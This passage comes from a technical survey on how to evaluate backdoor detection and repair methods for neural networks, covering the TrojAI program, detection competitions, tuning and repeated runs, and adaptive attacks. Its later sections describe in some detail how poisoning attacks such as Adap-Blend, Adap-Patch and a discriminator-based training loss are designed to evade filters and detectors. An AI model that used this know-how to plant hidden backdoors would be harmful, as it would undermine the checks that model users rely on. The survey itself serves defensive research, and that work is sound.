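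An ordinary user would struggle to repeat this. The two forests were trained on 288 and 480 labeled models, all similar to the ones they later classified. A user with one suspicious model from an unfamiliar source has no such training set.

### Natural trojans

Some of the clean models that detectors wrongly flagged in TrojAI may have had natural trojans, which are trigger-like weaknesses that a model acquires without an attacker. For example, a model that classifies aerial photographs might learn to associate soccer fields with schools. Someone could then disguise a military base as a school by building a soccer field on it.

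Reese and colleagues first searched for natural trojans by taking each team's best detector and listing every clean model that at least half of these detectors had misjudged. In the first 12 rounds, this gave 126 candidates among 1,730 clean test models, or about 7%. In most rounds, between 4% and 14% of the clean models were candidates, but three rounds had only one or two candidates each.

These figures count shared false alarms, which may have other causes. If only two teams qualified in a round, one mistaken team was enough to make a model a candidate. To look for causes, the researchers compared the candidates' training settings with those of 10,000 randomly chosen groups of the same size. Candidates tended to have had stronger adversarial training. In the March 2021 round, half of them were trained on grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets. That dataset may produce natural weaknesses,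 or it may be unlike the detectors' training data. Many models with the same training settings were not candidates.

The researchers then looked for actual weaknesses in models from the September 2022 image round by optimizing patches to make each classifier mislabel traffic signs. They tried several patch sizes and placed each patch either on the sign or in the background. Large patches fooled clean and backdoored models alike. Small patches on the sign, the closest match to the planted triggers, sometimes worked very well on backdoored models, but many of these were rediscoveries of the planted trigger. When the attacked class had its own trigger, 73% of the patches with an attack success rate (ASR) above 80% caused the same wrong label as that trigger. Apart from these rediscoveries, no small patch on a sign exceeded 80% ASR, while the planted triggers almost always worked.

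Reese and colleagues conclude that natural weaknesses exist but are less severe than planted backdoors, and that they did not seem to distort the program's scores. This is good evidence for one kind of trigger on one set of image models, but it does not cover natural features such as the soccer field.

They also proposed a way to measure those features. It compares a model's error rate on images of one class that have some property with its error rate on images of that class that lack it:

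- z = (p − p′) / √(p\*(1 − p\*)(1/n + 1/n′))

Here p and p′ are the error rates of the two groups, n and n′ are their numbers of images, and p\* is the error rate over both groups. In a classifier of satellite images, the largest z-score by time of day for military facilities had an absolute value of 14.3 and came from comparing images taken between 8:00 and 9:00 with all the others. A score this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, even though the researchers tried many time windows and kept the most extreme result.

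The z-score doesn't measure how serious a weakness is. Error rates of 40% on 500 images and 30% on 5,000 give a z of 4.6, while the same rates on ten times as many images give 14.6. The link may also not be causal, since images taken at that hour may come from particular regions. Reese and colleagues suggest checking whether models with high scores also cause more false alarms, but leave that test to future work.

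The program's experiments on natural trojans in language models examined planted triggers and found that poisoned models attended more to their own trigger words than clean models did. The program did not measure how common natural trojans are in these models.

Whether an alarm on a model with a natural trojan is a mistake depends on what the detector is meant to find. If it is meant to find tampering, the alarm is false, and a buyer who acts on it may reject an honest vendor. TrojAI scored alarms this way, labeling each model by how NIST had trained it. If the detector is meant to find models that an outsider can control with a simple pattern, the alarm may be correct, because the buyer faces much the same danger whether or not anyone planted the weakness. Reese and colleagues add that some of their detection methods can help find and fix such weaknesses.

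The second view has a practical limit, because a large enough patch fools almost any image classifier. A detector that warned about every such weakness would flag nearly every model and would not help a buyer choose between them. An evaluator can count every flagged clean model as a false positive and then test the trigger that the detector recovered. If the trigger's ASR on new images is far above what similar patches achieve on other clean models, the report can list the alarm separately as a real weakness. A detector that returns only a probability provides no trigger to test, so its developers cannot claim that its false alarms found real weaknesses.

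### The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge

Mazeika and colleagues ran their competition in 2022 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In one track, contestants detected backdoored models. In another, they analyzed such models by naming the target class or reconstructing the trigger. In a third, they trained backdoored models meant to be hard to detect.

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes a contest's detection data, which covered four image tasks. Each task used a single architecture, such as a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 or a vision transformer for traffic signs, and contestants had 250 training models per task. The organizers ranked detectors by AUC, so contestants didn't need the well-calibrated probabilities that TrojAI's early rounds rewarded.

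The competition also hid less than TrojAI did. The organizers released the test models and withheld only their labels, so contestants could study the models directly, which TrojAI's sealed software prevented. Keeping the labels secret made the data harder to use afterward. To evaluate a new weight classifier, *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* had to hold out 10% of the training models, or about 25 per task, and average the AUC over several trials. Releasing the labels after a competition closes would let later researchers use the full test set, though it would no longer be hidden.

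In the evasion track, contestants made the backdoors and the organizers ran detectors on them, whereas in TrojAI the organizers made all the backdoors and the teams only tried to find them. Some evasion-track contestants pushed two detectors below an AUC of 0.5. The organizers also supplied the backdoors in the detection track, so a high score there doesn't show how well a detector would do against those contestants' backdoors.

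### What a competition adds and leaves out

Researchers who publish a detector usually choose the test models, run the software and decide which results to report. In a competition, other people do all three, so failures are easier to see. One team made many submissions to TrojAI's February 2021 round without coming close to passing, and a paper about its method might never have appeared. Running every detector on the same hidden models also lets researchers find models that most detectors misclassify, as the search for natural trojans did.

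The organizers' choices still limit the results. In a 2023 edition of the NeurIPS challenge that used a language model, for example, the organizers may have made the triggers easier to find than necessary, according to *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024). TrojAI also bans human help, whereas in practice a company might ask an analyst to examine any model that the software flags.

Competition results also depend on who enters. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), an account of a European Space Agency competition, counts at most 18 teams in the 2022 detection track. Reese and colleagues had hoped for more participation in TrojAI from outside researchers. A low top score may therefore mean that few people tried, and a strong method whose developers never entered will not appear on the leaderboard.

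## Tuning, repeated runs and reproducing published results

Most defenses have settings to choose, such as how many neurons to prune or how long to fine-tune. An evaluator who planted the backdoor can try many values and keep the one with the lowest ASR. A real defender cannot do this, because measuring ASR requires the trigger. Results obtained this way show what the method could do for someone who already knows the attack.

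### A threshold chosen by watching ASR

Lowering the threshold of the pruning defense in *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) makes the repair stronger. The paper plots ASR and clean accuracy against the threshold, starting at about 32, and identifies 6 and 7 as the best trade-offs. At 7, ASR fell from 81.61% to 48.42% and clean accuracy fell by 1.7%. Lowering the threshold to 6 reduced ASR to 42.99% but also reduced clean accuracy further.

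A defender would be able to plot only the accuracy curve. Accuracy stayed high while ASR was falling, so the defender would have no obvious reason to stop at a threshold of 7 instead of 10 or 15. The same numbers would be fair evidence if the researchers had fixed a rule in advance, such as lowering the threshold until accuracy falls by two points, because a defender could follow that rule too.

The choice of layer to prune, the number of training steps and even the choice of which version of the method to publish can leak information about the trigger in the same way.

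### Choosing by clean accuracy

*Fine-Pruning* (2018) prunes neurons until accuracy on a clean validation set has dropped by a preset amount, so the defender needs only clean data to decide when to stop. With an allowed drop of 4%, ASR fell from 99% to 0% for a face-recognition backdoor, from 77% to 13% for a speech one and from 98% to 35% for a traffic-sign one. ASR dropped sharply only after 68% to 82% of the neurons had been pruned, depending on the model. Pruning a fixed 70% would therefore have been enough for some of these models and too little for others, whereas the accuracy limit lets the amount of pruning vary by model.

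A rule that stops pruning when accuracy drops fails if accuracy falls before the attack success rate (ASR) does. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020) covers a server that trains a model jointly with many participants and has no triggered images. The server stops pruning when test accuracy drops by more than 1% between two checks. For one of the two backdoors in the paper's pruning comparison, ASR began to fall only after accuracy had dropped, so a server following this rule may stop too early.

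*Temporal Poisoning* (2026) reports a similar failure with clean-label backdoors in spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in pulses. Pruning never removed the backdoor when it was allowed to reduce accuracy by at most four points. The paper attributes this to clean-label triggers ending up in neurons that ordinary inputs also use. An evaluator who watched ASR could have kept pruning until it fell, which would have made the defense look more successful.

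Fine-tuning needs a limit on how long it runs. Eggen and colleagues note that it always succeeds if it continues long enough, because it eventually amounts to retraining the model. They therefore limited it to five passes through the data. A paper should justify this limit by the resources a defender would have, not by when the backdoor disappears.

### Planting a backdoor to tune against

A defender can also measure ASR on a backdoor of their own. *Pick your Poison* describes the procedure:

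1. The defender copies the suspect model and chooses a simple BadNets trigger.
2. The defender puts the trigger on some trusted images, changes their labels, and fine-tunes the copy on them until it learns the backdoor.
3. The defender tries different settings on the copy and measures ASR with the known trigger.
4. The defender applies the best settings to the original model.

The researchers tried more than 20 configurations of each defense on each dataset. NAD fine-tunes a "teacher" copy of the model and then trains the original to imitate the teacher's internal responses. For this defense, they varied the number of teacher training steps from 1,000 to 2,000, the imitation strength from 100 to 10,000, and one other setting.

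This method leaks nothing about the real attack, but the best settings for a planted BadNets backdoor may not suit another kind. Wu and colleagues found that NAD could not reduce ASR against Blended without strong imitation, but too much imitation severely damaged clean accuracy. A backdoor the defender added in a short fine-tuning run may also be easier to remove than one the attacker planted during full training. Tuning on two or three different kinds of trigger would reduce the first problem but not the second.

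An evaluator follows the same principle by holding some attacks back for the final test, as with a shared benchmark.

Some methods avoid having to choose a single value for a setting. *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling* (2019) reconstructs a distribution of possible triggers, and the best value of one setting depends on the strength of the attack, which the defender does not know. The method therefore combines models built with different values. The combination does not always beat a single model with a well-chosen value, but the defender no longer has to guess that value.

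Detectors need tuning too. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, object that most earlier detectors for language models need known clean models, known backdoored ones, or both to set their parameters. A defender with a clean model for the task could use that model instead. Their method ranks candidate trigger words with a score that includes a penalty, and the ranking depends heavily on the penalty's weight. In their example, where the trigger was "Tell me seriously," the word "seriously" ranked 830th among about 30,000 candidates with no penalty and second with a weight of 50. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot check its rank, so Li and colleagues propose a separate procedure for choosing the weight.

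### Default settings or equal tuning

When researchers compare a new defense with older ones, a common way to get a misleading result is to tune the new one carefully and run the others with the default settings in their code.

Abad and colleagues kept every defense at its published defaults, although this probably understated how well several of them work. They call this the only fair and realistic option, since most papers had found their settings by experiment and didn't explain how to choose them in a new situation. Their guidelines allow researchers comparing a new defense with others to either use the defaults for all of them or spend the same effort tuning each one.

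A defense's default settings may not work on a new dataset. *BaDExpert* (2023), which introduced the BadExpert input filter, states that the filter's threshold may need a different value for each model and attack. However, on CIFAR-10, one fixed value kept ASR below 20% for every attack in the paper and reduced accuracy by at most 5%. Abad and colleagues ran the filter with default settings on CIFAR-100 and measured an average ASR of 66.8% at the lowest poisoning rate and 98.7% at the highest. The two tests used different attacks and networks, so the threshold may not be the only cause of the difference, but a user with a new dataset would have little reason to rely on the CIFAR-10 value.

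Equal tuning gives each method a better chance, but it takes much more computing time. The 2,798 successful runs by Abad and colleagues took more than 170 days, about an hour and a half each. Trying 20 configurations for each run would have taken more than nine years. Tuning each method once per dataset and network, on a single planted backdoor, would take far less. With 13 defenses, three datasets and four networks, at 20 configurations each, it would add 3,120 runs and roughly double the computing time.

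"Equal effort" also needs a definition. Trying twenty configurations is thorough for a method with one setting but barely explores a method with five. Giving each method the same computing time instead would favor fast methods. Papers can at least report the range of values tried for each method, the number of trials, and the rule used to choose the final configuration, so that readers can judge whether a baseline was tuned reasonably well.

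### What the consistency score measures

Abad and colleagues used MADS, their score for how much a defense's ASR differs between datasets, to judge how well default settings carry over. Most defenses varied widely, and some of the low scores came from ruined models.

MADS also depends on the attack. AdvDoor's undefended ASR was roughly 4% on MNIST, 98% on CIFAR-100 and 0% on ImageNet-1K, so a defense that did nothing would have a MADS of about 43 points against AdvDoor. It would have a MADS of only about 8 against BadNets, which worked on all three datasets. A high MADS may therefore be partly due to attacks that failed on some datasets, rather than to settings that don't transfer.

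Excluding combinations where the undefended attack fails would remove most of this effect, and computing the same kind of score for clean accuracy would reveal the ruined models. To learn whether better settings could fix an inconsistent defense, an evaluator would also have to tune it separately on each dataset and measure how far the score falls.

### How sensitive defenses are to their settings

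Wu and colleagues varied one important setting of each defense and tested it against BadNets and Blended, using CIFAR-10, PreAct-ResNet18 and a 5% poisoning rate. The results for ABL and I-BAU changed little. ASR and clean accuracy both changed a great deal for the pruning methods ANP, CLP and EP, which did well only with particular settings. Published results for these pruning methods therefore depend heavily on how the pruning strength was chosen.

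A defense that tolerates different settings on CIFAR-10 may still fail elsewhere. ABL was one of the methods least sensitive to settings in the study by Wu and colleagues, yet with default settings it made every ImageNet-1K model that Abad and colleagues reported unusable. Wu and colleagues also changed only one setting at a time, so they could not detect settings that matter only in combination.

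Attack settings also affect results. In the same study, the LC attack weakened considerably when its visibility setting fell below 0.2, and WaNet worked well only when its grid size, which controls the warping, was large enough. If two papers report different results for the same defense against WaNet, the attacks they tested may have differed in strength.

For the TrojAI program, Reese and colleagues studied the settings of detectors. They first tried two standard methods of sensitivity analysis, Sobol and FAST, which divide the variation in a detector's output among its settings. For a setting X and an output Y, the basic quantity is:

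- S = variance of E(Y | X) / variance of Y

E(Y | X) is the average output at each value of X, taken over all the other settings. If S is close to 1, X alone explains nearly all the variation in the output. The researchers wanted an uncertainty below about 10% of the estimate, but the Sobol method almost never achieved this with the number of samples they could run. FAST did better on some models with 2,048 samples. They concluded that both methods often needed too much computation and used simpler plots instead.

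The main experiment covered ICSI-2, a detector with an AUC of 0.987 in an object-detection round. Six settings affected the detector's training. For each one, the researchers tried 128 values while keeping the other five settings at their recommended values. They retrained the detector for each value and ran it on 119 models, which gave 15,232 verdicts per setting. The table gives the number of wrong verdicts, those where the detector's probability was on the wrong side of 0.5.

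| Setting | Wrong verdicts | Share | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of features each tree may use | 3,135 | 20.6% | 0.70 |
| Learning rate | 1,559 | 10.2% | 0.56 |
| Number of trees | 920 | 6.0% | 0.86 |
| Maximum tree depth | 818 | 5.4% | 1.00 |
| Examples needed to split a branch | 212 | 1.4% | 0.00 |
| Examples needed in a final branch | 158 | 1.0% | 0.00 |

The last column shows how far the values that gave wrong verdicts overlap with the values that gave right ones. The last two settings had no overlap, so a user can avoid most errors by staying out of one range. For the other four, the same values gave right answers on some models and wrong answers on others, so no range is clearly safe. This detector had one of the best scores in its round, but one poorly chosen setting could make it much worse.

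The number of wrong verdicts does not always measure a detector's sensitivity to a setting. Another detector, Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, had 1,024 wrong verdicts when the researchers varied a noise setting. That is exactly eight models times 128 values, and no verdict stood out from the others for the same model. The detector probably misjudged the same eight models at every value, and the setting probably had no effect. In a decision-tree analysis, the learning rate mattered most for this detector, while both the learning rate and the number of features mattered for ICSI-2.

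The results cover two detectors in one round, and the researchers varied only one training setting at a time. In a separate test on malware models, a detector's output tended to vary more when the researchers changed a setting on models where it did badly. A defender could use this without labels by running a detector with several reasonable settings and treating a verdict that keeps changing as unreliable.

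One team used an extreme form of the probability clipping described earlier, limiting its detector's outputs to 0 and 0.92. It got the lowest cross-entropy of its round, 0.147, with an AUC of 0.958. Another submission had a higher AUC, 0.992, but a worse cross-entropy, 0.244.

### Which runs to repeat

Results can change even when every setting stays the same. Abad and colleagues ran each defense ten times against BadNets on CIFAR-100, with ResNet-18 and a 0.5% poisoning rate. Clean accuracy was stable for most defenses, but ASR varied widely for more than half of them. A single run can therefore give a reasonable estimate of how much clean accuracy a defense loses without reliably showing whether it works. The low poisoning rate may have increased the variation, since weak backdoors are more sensitive to chance.

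Several steps involve chance, and each needs its own repeats:

- **The poisoned images.** The choice of images affects ASR, especially at low poisoning rates.
- **The training of the backdoored model.** Starting weights and the order of the images vary from run to run.
- **The defender's clean data.** *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses five random splits for each of three amounts of data: 5%, 2.5% and 1.75%.
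- **The defense itself.** Many methods start from random values or process images in random order.

Repeating only the last step is cheap, because the evaluator can reuse one backdoored model, but the results may look more reliable than they are. Suppose ASR after repair has a standard deviation of σ_M between models and σ_R between repairs of the same model. With M models and R repairs of each:

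- Variance of the average ASR = σ_M² / M + σ_R² / (M × R)

Suppose the standard deviation is 20 points between separately trained models (σ_M) and 5 points between repairs of the same model (σ_R). Averaging ten repairs of one model gives a standard error of about 20 points, even though the ten results will mostly agree to within a few points. Repairing ten separately trained models once each reduces the standard error to about 6.5 points. Evaluators should therefore spend extra runs on new models first. When comparing two defenses, they should apply both to the same models and average the differences, so that a model with an unusually weak backdoor affects both equally.

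### How to report the spread

Abad and colleagues recommend reporting the mean together with the standard deviation, the interquartile range (IQR) or the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Each can mislead when ASR is very low in some runs and very high in others. Suppose a defense leaves ASR at 2% in eight runs and 95% in two. The mean is about 21% and the standard deviation is 39 points, though no run came near 21%. The IQR, the range of the middle half of the results, is zero and does not reflect the two failures.

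The coefficient of variation can also mislead, because it divides the standard deviation by the mean. A defense with an ASR of 1%, give or take 1 point, has a coefficient of 100%, while one with an ASR of 50%, give or take 10 points, has a coefficient of only 20%, even though the first protects the user much better. For ASR, it is safest to plot or list every run, which takes only one line of a table for ten runs, and to give the worst one.

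Occasional failures are easy to miss with only a few runs. If a defense fails in 20% of runs, the chance of seeing no failures is 80% with one run, 51% with three and 11% with ten.

Papers should also state whether "±" means a standard deviation or a standard error. The standard deviation measures how much single runs vary, while the standard error measures the uncertainty of the average and shrinks with more runs. In *Temporal Poisoning*, the two largest drops in ASR after pruning were 25 and 28 points, with standard errors of 14 and 27. The paper attributes both to random variation. Neither drop is clear evidence that pruning works, but a rough 95% interval for the first runs from about −2 to 52 points, so a large effect is still possible, and more runs would be needed to settle the question.

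### Results that others could not reproduce

In *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020), Veldanda and Garg tested five defenses against nine backdoored models and found that none worked against all nine. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for five of the models. An asterisk means that the researchers had to tell Neural Cleanse the target class.

| Backdoor | No defense | Fine-pruning | Neural Cleanse |
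|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-label noise on digits | 100% | 14.7% | 4.8%* |
| Post-it note on traffic signs | 99.8% | 99.7% | 12.4% |
| Sunglasses on faces | 100% | 96.0% | 38.1%* |
| Lipstick on faces | 91.5% | 90.5% | 28.4%* |
| Triangle and square together | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.8%* |

Fine-pruning worked against a sunglasses backdoor in the paper that introduced it. Veldanda and Garg trained the same backdoor with different learning rates, batch sizes, starting weights and other details, and found models in which clean images also activated the backdoor's neurons. Pruning could not isolate the backdoor in these models, so the defense failed. Garg co-invented fine-pruning, so a faulty implementation is an unlikely explanation. However, they searched for the most effective attacks, so the results show how fine-pruning performs against a determined attacker rather than an average one.

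The one success of fine-pruning is also weaker than it looks. The digit model's clean accuracy was only 89.0% before the repair and rose to 99.1% afterward. An owner would be suspicious of a digit classifier with such low accuracy. The low initial accuracy also fits the explanation by Wu and colleagues that fine-tuning changes a model more when it has not yet fitted the clean data.

The other defenses failed to transfer for different reasons. ABS, which looks for a single neuron that can switch on the backdoor, was available only as an executable program for CIFAR-10 and one architecture, so Veldanda and Garg could test it on only one model, where it failed. They could not run the generative method on most of their backdoors because it requires the trigger's size and location. It ran out of time on one of the remaining backdoors and could not identify the target class on others.

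The original results may be correct despite these failures. Fine-pruning may have worked exactly as reported on the models used in the original tests. But the failures show that the original claims were narrower than readers probably assumed, since none specified the attacker's learning rate. Researchers can reduce the risk of such failures by training their test models with several learning rates and batch sizes before claiming that a defense works.

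### Code, run time and the cost of checking

Reproducing a result usually starts with the code. Abad and colleagues found that about 80% of the 183 papers released code. Released code may still not run on a new problem. The team could not apply UNICORN to grayscale images without modifying it, and Incompatibility Clustering, AIBD and PDB sometimes did not finish within ten hours. Some ImageNet-1K runs had not finished after 24 hours, and others failed after using more than 300 gigabytes of memory.

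Only about 5% of the papers report how long the defense takes to run, so users often cannot tell in advance whether a method is practical. The running time may depend on whether the model has a backdoor. Spectral Signatures, Reback and CBD took about as long with a backdoor as without one, but other defenses were noticeably faster or slower on clean models. A useful report gives both times, along with the time for ordinary training on the same hardware.

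The 170 days of computing covered only successful runs. Including preparation, mistakes and repeated experiments, the study used the full yearly allowance of two accounts on Snellius, the Dutch national supercomputer. Abad and colleagues therefore propose a public set of verified baseline results that new papers could cite without running every older defense again.

A single team can still do a careful test if it plans its runs. Suppose it compares a new defense with four older ones on the suite of 52 models described earlier. The team could tune each defense on a planted SIG backdoor, which is not in the suite, with 20 configurations for each of the four combinations of dataset and network, or 80 runs per defense. Training every model in the suite with three random seeds adds 156 repairs per defense, for a total of 1,180 runs across the five defenses. At an hour and a half each, the runs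 would take about 74 days on one graphics processor, not counting the training of the models. The team could then train more models for the combinations where the three runs disagree, and report all the runs, including the first three.

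## Testing against an attacker who knows the defense

A fixed test suite cannot support a security claim by itself, however varied its attacks, because the claim covers anything an attacker with certain abilities might do, including trying one backdoor after another until one gets through. Testing the claim therefore requires adaptive attacks designed against that particular defense.

Small changes to an old attack can be enough to evade a defense. *BELT* (2023) modifies four older backdoor attacks so that they evade seven recent defenses with almost no loss of attack success or ordinary accuracy. The modified BadNets evades ABS and MOTH, which both detect the original version. Tests using only the original BadNets would have made both defenses look reliable.

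### The precedent from adversarial examples

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) summarizes how researchers learned this earlier with adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detection methods they examined. Athalye and colleagues then studied nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading AI conference. Seven mainly hid the gradients that standard attacks follow and did little to make the model harder to fool, and the team got around all seven.

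Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke another thirteen defenses, even though the papers proposing them had included adaptive tests. For each one, they read the paper for reasons the defense might fail and turned the most promising reason into a new objective for the attack to optimize. They then repeated the process using what they had learned. They argue that a claim of robustness needs support from a strong adaptive test, but they do not claim that the thirteen techniques are worthless.

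Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, list common mistakes in testing a defense against an attacker who knows how it works. They warn that their checklist is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation, and that following it without thinking about the particular defense will probably do harm.

Defenses against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to break its rules, need to be tested with adaptive attacks for the same reason. Adaptive tests of backdoor defenses tend to take more computation than tests with adversarial examples, because the attacker usually has to train a new model for each attempt. A developer may stop after a few attempts, so readers need to know how many there were.

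### Steps of an adaptive test

1. Name the assumption the defense relies on. A paper may leave it unstated, but the evaluator can usually find it by asking what the method measures and why a backdoor would change that measurement.
2. State what the attacker knows and controls. A reasonable default is that the attacker knows the method, its code and its settings, but not the defender's private clean images or random seeds. The attacker may control only some training data or the whole training process. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* classifies attacks by this degree of control.
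3. Build an attack that violates the assumption and still works. The evaluator sets a minimum ASR and clean accuracy beforehand, then checks directly that the attack broke the assumption. Simple changes are worth trying early, since training for longer or more gently was enough to defeat some detectors for language models.
4. Spend a stated amount of effort. The report gives the number of attack designs, settings and trained models, which should at least match the effort spent on tuning the defense.
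5. Report the defense's result together with the price the attacker paid. The price may be a lower ASR, lower clean accuracy, more altered images, a more visible trigger, longer training or greater access.

An attack can refute a developer's claim about a defense only if the claim covers that kind of attack. If the developer claims that the defense removes trigger patches of up to 3 by 3 pixels, a trigger that covers the whole image does not refute the claim, though it may show that the claim is too narrow to be useful.

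### Defenses that look for a separate cluster

Filters such as Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering rely on the assumption that poisoned and clean images form separate groups inside the network. This assumption, called latent separability, is one of the four that Khaddaj and colleagues identified.

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, tried to break this assumption by altering training data alone. They suggest two reasons why the groups separate. The model learns a very strong signal for the trigger, which has to outweigh everything else in the image, and it learns a shortcut that ignores the image's content. Their attack has two components:

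- **Correctly labeled images with the trigger.** The attacker adds the trigger to images from all classes, gives some of them the target label and leaves the correct label on the rest. Each image keeps its correct label with probability η. The model can no longer answer "airplane" whenever it sees the trigger, so it has to combine the trigger with the image's content.
- **Weakened and varied triggers.** The training images contain faint or partial versions of the trigger, and the attacker uses the full version on the finished model. The stronger trigger makes up for some of the success lost to the correctly labeled images. The variation also spreads the poisoned images out, so they are less likely to form one cluster.

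Qi and colleagues built two attacks this way. Adap-Blend cuts the Hello Kitty picture from the Blended attack into 16 pieces and mixes a random half of them into each training image it alters, at 15% strength. To trigger the backdoor later, the attacker mixes in the whole picture at 20%. With η at one half, the attack uses 150 mislabeled images and 150 correctly labeled ones. Adap-Patch puts one of four semi-transparent patches on each training image it alters, and the attacker triggers the finished model with two solid patches. With η at two thirds, this attack uses 150 mislabeled images and 300 correctly labeled ones.

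On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, clean accuracy was 91.6% under Adap-Blend and 91.5% under Adap-Patch, compared with 92.0% without poisoning. Without a defense, their attack success rates were 76.5% and 97.5%, respectively. The table gives the share of mislabeled images that four filters removed. It pairs each adaptive attack with an ordinary one that has the same trigger images and 150 mislabeled images. SCAn and SPECTRE are later filters that use more refined statistics.

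| Filter | Blended | Adap-Blend | Ordinary patches | Adap-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 53.8% | 13.3% | 62.7% | 10.0% |
| Activation Clustering | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SCAn | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.0% | 0.0% |
| SPECTRE | 96.4% | 6.9% | 94.7% | 0.0% |

The SPECTRE results show the difference between ordinary and adaptive attacks most clearly. After SPECTRE filtered the data and the researchers retrained the model, the attack success rate (ASR) was 5.7% for Blended, an ordinary attack, but 69.0% for Adap-Blend and 94.8% for Adap-Patch. Activation Clustering found none of the poisoned images in the adaptive attacks, but it also found none in either ordinary attack, so its results are little evidence that the adaptive attacks are harder to detect.

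The comparison also depends on which images count as poisoned. Qi and colleagues count only the mislabeled ones, because the others do not plant the backdoor. The usual definition of the poisoning rate counts every image the attacker alters, which is all 300 in Adap-Blend. When the researchers raised the ordinary Blended attack to 300 images, Activation Clustering removed 85.3% of them and SCAn removed 94.7%. With 300 images in both attacks, the adaptive design makes a large difference to all four filters.

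Qi and colleagues gave the defenses some advantages, which makes the filters' failure more convincing. The number of images that two of the filters remove depends on the true number of mislabeled images, which a real defender would not know. The researchers also trained the models with and without data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and reported whichever result was better for the defense.

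### Which parts of the attack matter, and what they cost

Qi and colleagues then removed one component of Adap-Blend at a time and tested what was left against SPECTRE.

| Version | ASR with no defense | Mislabeled images removed | ASR after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Adap-Blend | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| No correctly labeled images | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| No weakened or varied triggers | 52.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |

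Both components are necessary. Poisoning fewer images did not work by itself. When the ordinary Blended attack poisoned only 50 images, SPECTRE still removed 84% of them.

Evading detection lowers the attack's ASR. Adding 200 correctly labeled images to 150 mislabeled ones was enough to keep SPECTRE from finding any of the mislabeled ones, but it also lowered the undefended ASR from 89.0% to 74.1%. Adding 450 lowered it to 56.5%.

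The attack also becomes noticeably easier to detect with 1,000 mislabeled images, so the attacker has to keep the poisoning rate low. Its success varies with the network. Spectral Signatures removed more than half of the mislabeled images on VGG-16 but about 3% on MobileNet-V2. Qi and colleagues could still see a difference between poisoned and clean images when they fitted a linear boundary using the true labels, so a better filter might be able to use that difference.

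Defenses that rest on other assumptions sometimes still worked. Neural Cleanse reduced Adap-Patch's attack success rate to 2.2% but left Adap-Blend's at 72.4%. NAD reduced the two rates to 19.5% and 9.5%, respectively, though clean accuracy fell to about 81%. These results support combining defenses with different assumptions, but an attacker could adapt to those as well.

STRIP caught 99% of inputs with Adap-Patch's usual trigger, which had an attack success rate (ASR) of 97.5%. When the attacker used fainter patches on the same trained model, STRIP caught only 35% and the ASR was 59.7%. With a single patch, STRIP caught 5.3%, but the attack worked only about a quarter of the time. The attacker can switch between these triggers after the model is in use, without retraining it.

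### Attackers who control training

An attacker who trains the model can aim at the defense directly. Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, added a second network, called a discriminator, that tries to tell triggered inputs from clean ones by the model's internal responses. The attacker trains the model to classify well and to confuse the discriminator at the same time, by minimizing:

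- L(f(x), y) − λ · L_D(D(H(x)), B(x))

Here L is the ordinary classification loss of the model f, and H(x) is the model's internal response to input x. D is the discriminator, L_D is its loss, and B(x) is 1 if x has the trigger and 0 if not. The number λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to hiding the backdoor.

The researchers planted an ordinary backdoor, a white square on 5% of the training images, and then repeated the attack with the extra term, using two datasets and two networks. After filtering by Spectral Signatures and retraining, ASR was at most 1.5% for the ordinary backdoor and 90% to 97% for the hidden one. With Activation Clustering, it was at most 1.9% for the ordinary backdoor and 74% to 96% for the hidden one. The researchers helped Activation Clustering by always deleting the group with the larger share of poisoned images, whereas a real defender would have to work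 out which group that was.

The experiment tests the two filters only when the defender uses the attacker's model to decide which images to delete. A defender who has the training data can train a new model on it and examine that one instead. The attacker's extra term would then have no effect, and the white squares would presumably stand out as they did in the ordinary attack. Qi and colleagues' attack is a stronger test of these filters because it changes only the training data.

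The assumption that the attacker controls training is more realistic for a pruning defense, because its user receives a finished model. Tan and Shokri tested two strategies against a method that removes the neurons whose responses differ most between clean and triggered inputs. The first, designed only for that method, shrank the responses of the backdoor's neurons so that pruning removed useful neurons first. Accuracy fell sharply and ASR rose. The second, the general strategy with the discriminator, needed 1,000 passes through the data to evade pruning, compared with 30 to evade the two filters. Even then, pruning could remove the backdoor completely, but only by reducing accuracy to 20% on CIFAR-10.

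Pruning had already failed against the ordinary backdoor in two of the four combinations of dataset and network, so Tan and Shokri excluded those combinations from this part of the study. They were right to, because testing a defense that already fails against an ordinary attack cannot show what an adaptive attack adds. Their two tables of filtering results omit the clean accuracy of the attacker's models, so readers cannot see the full loss of accuracy.

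### Staying within the detector's own claim

Attackers can often evade a detector by using a kind of trigger it was never meant to find. *On Model Outsourcing Adaptive Attacks to Deep Learning Backdoor Defenses* (2024) calls this relatively straightforward and takes on the harder task of evading detectors under their own stated conditions. Its attacker trains a model for someone else and uses only a small white square as the trigger, with an attack success rate above 97%. The method regulates training while making the backdoor respond more narrowly to the exact trigger.

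The attack evaded Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD, the three detectors in the evasion track of the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, where it won second prize. It also evaded two newer detectors, FeatureRE and Beatrix. These detectors work in quite different ways, which suggests that combining several would not necessarily stop an informed attacker. The trigger is one that detectors should find easily, so the failures fall within the scope of their developers' claims.

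### A defense revised in reply

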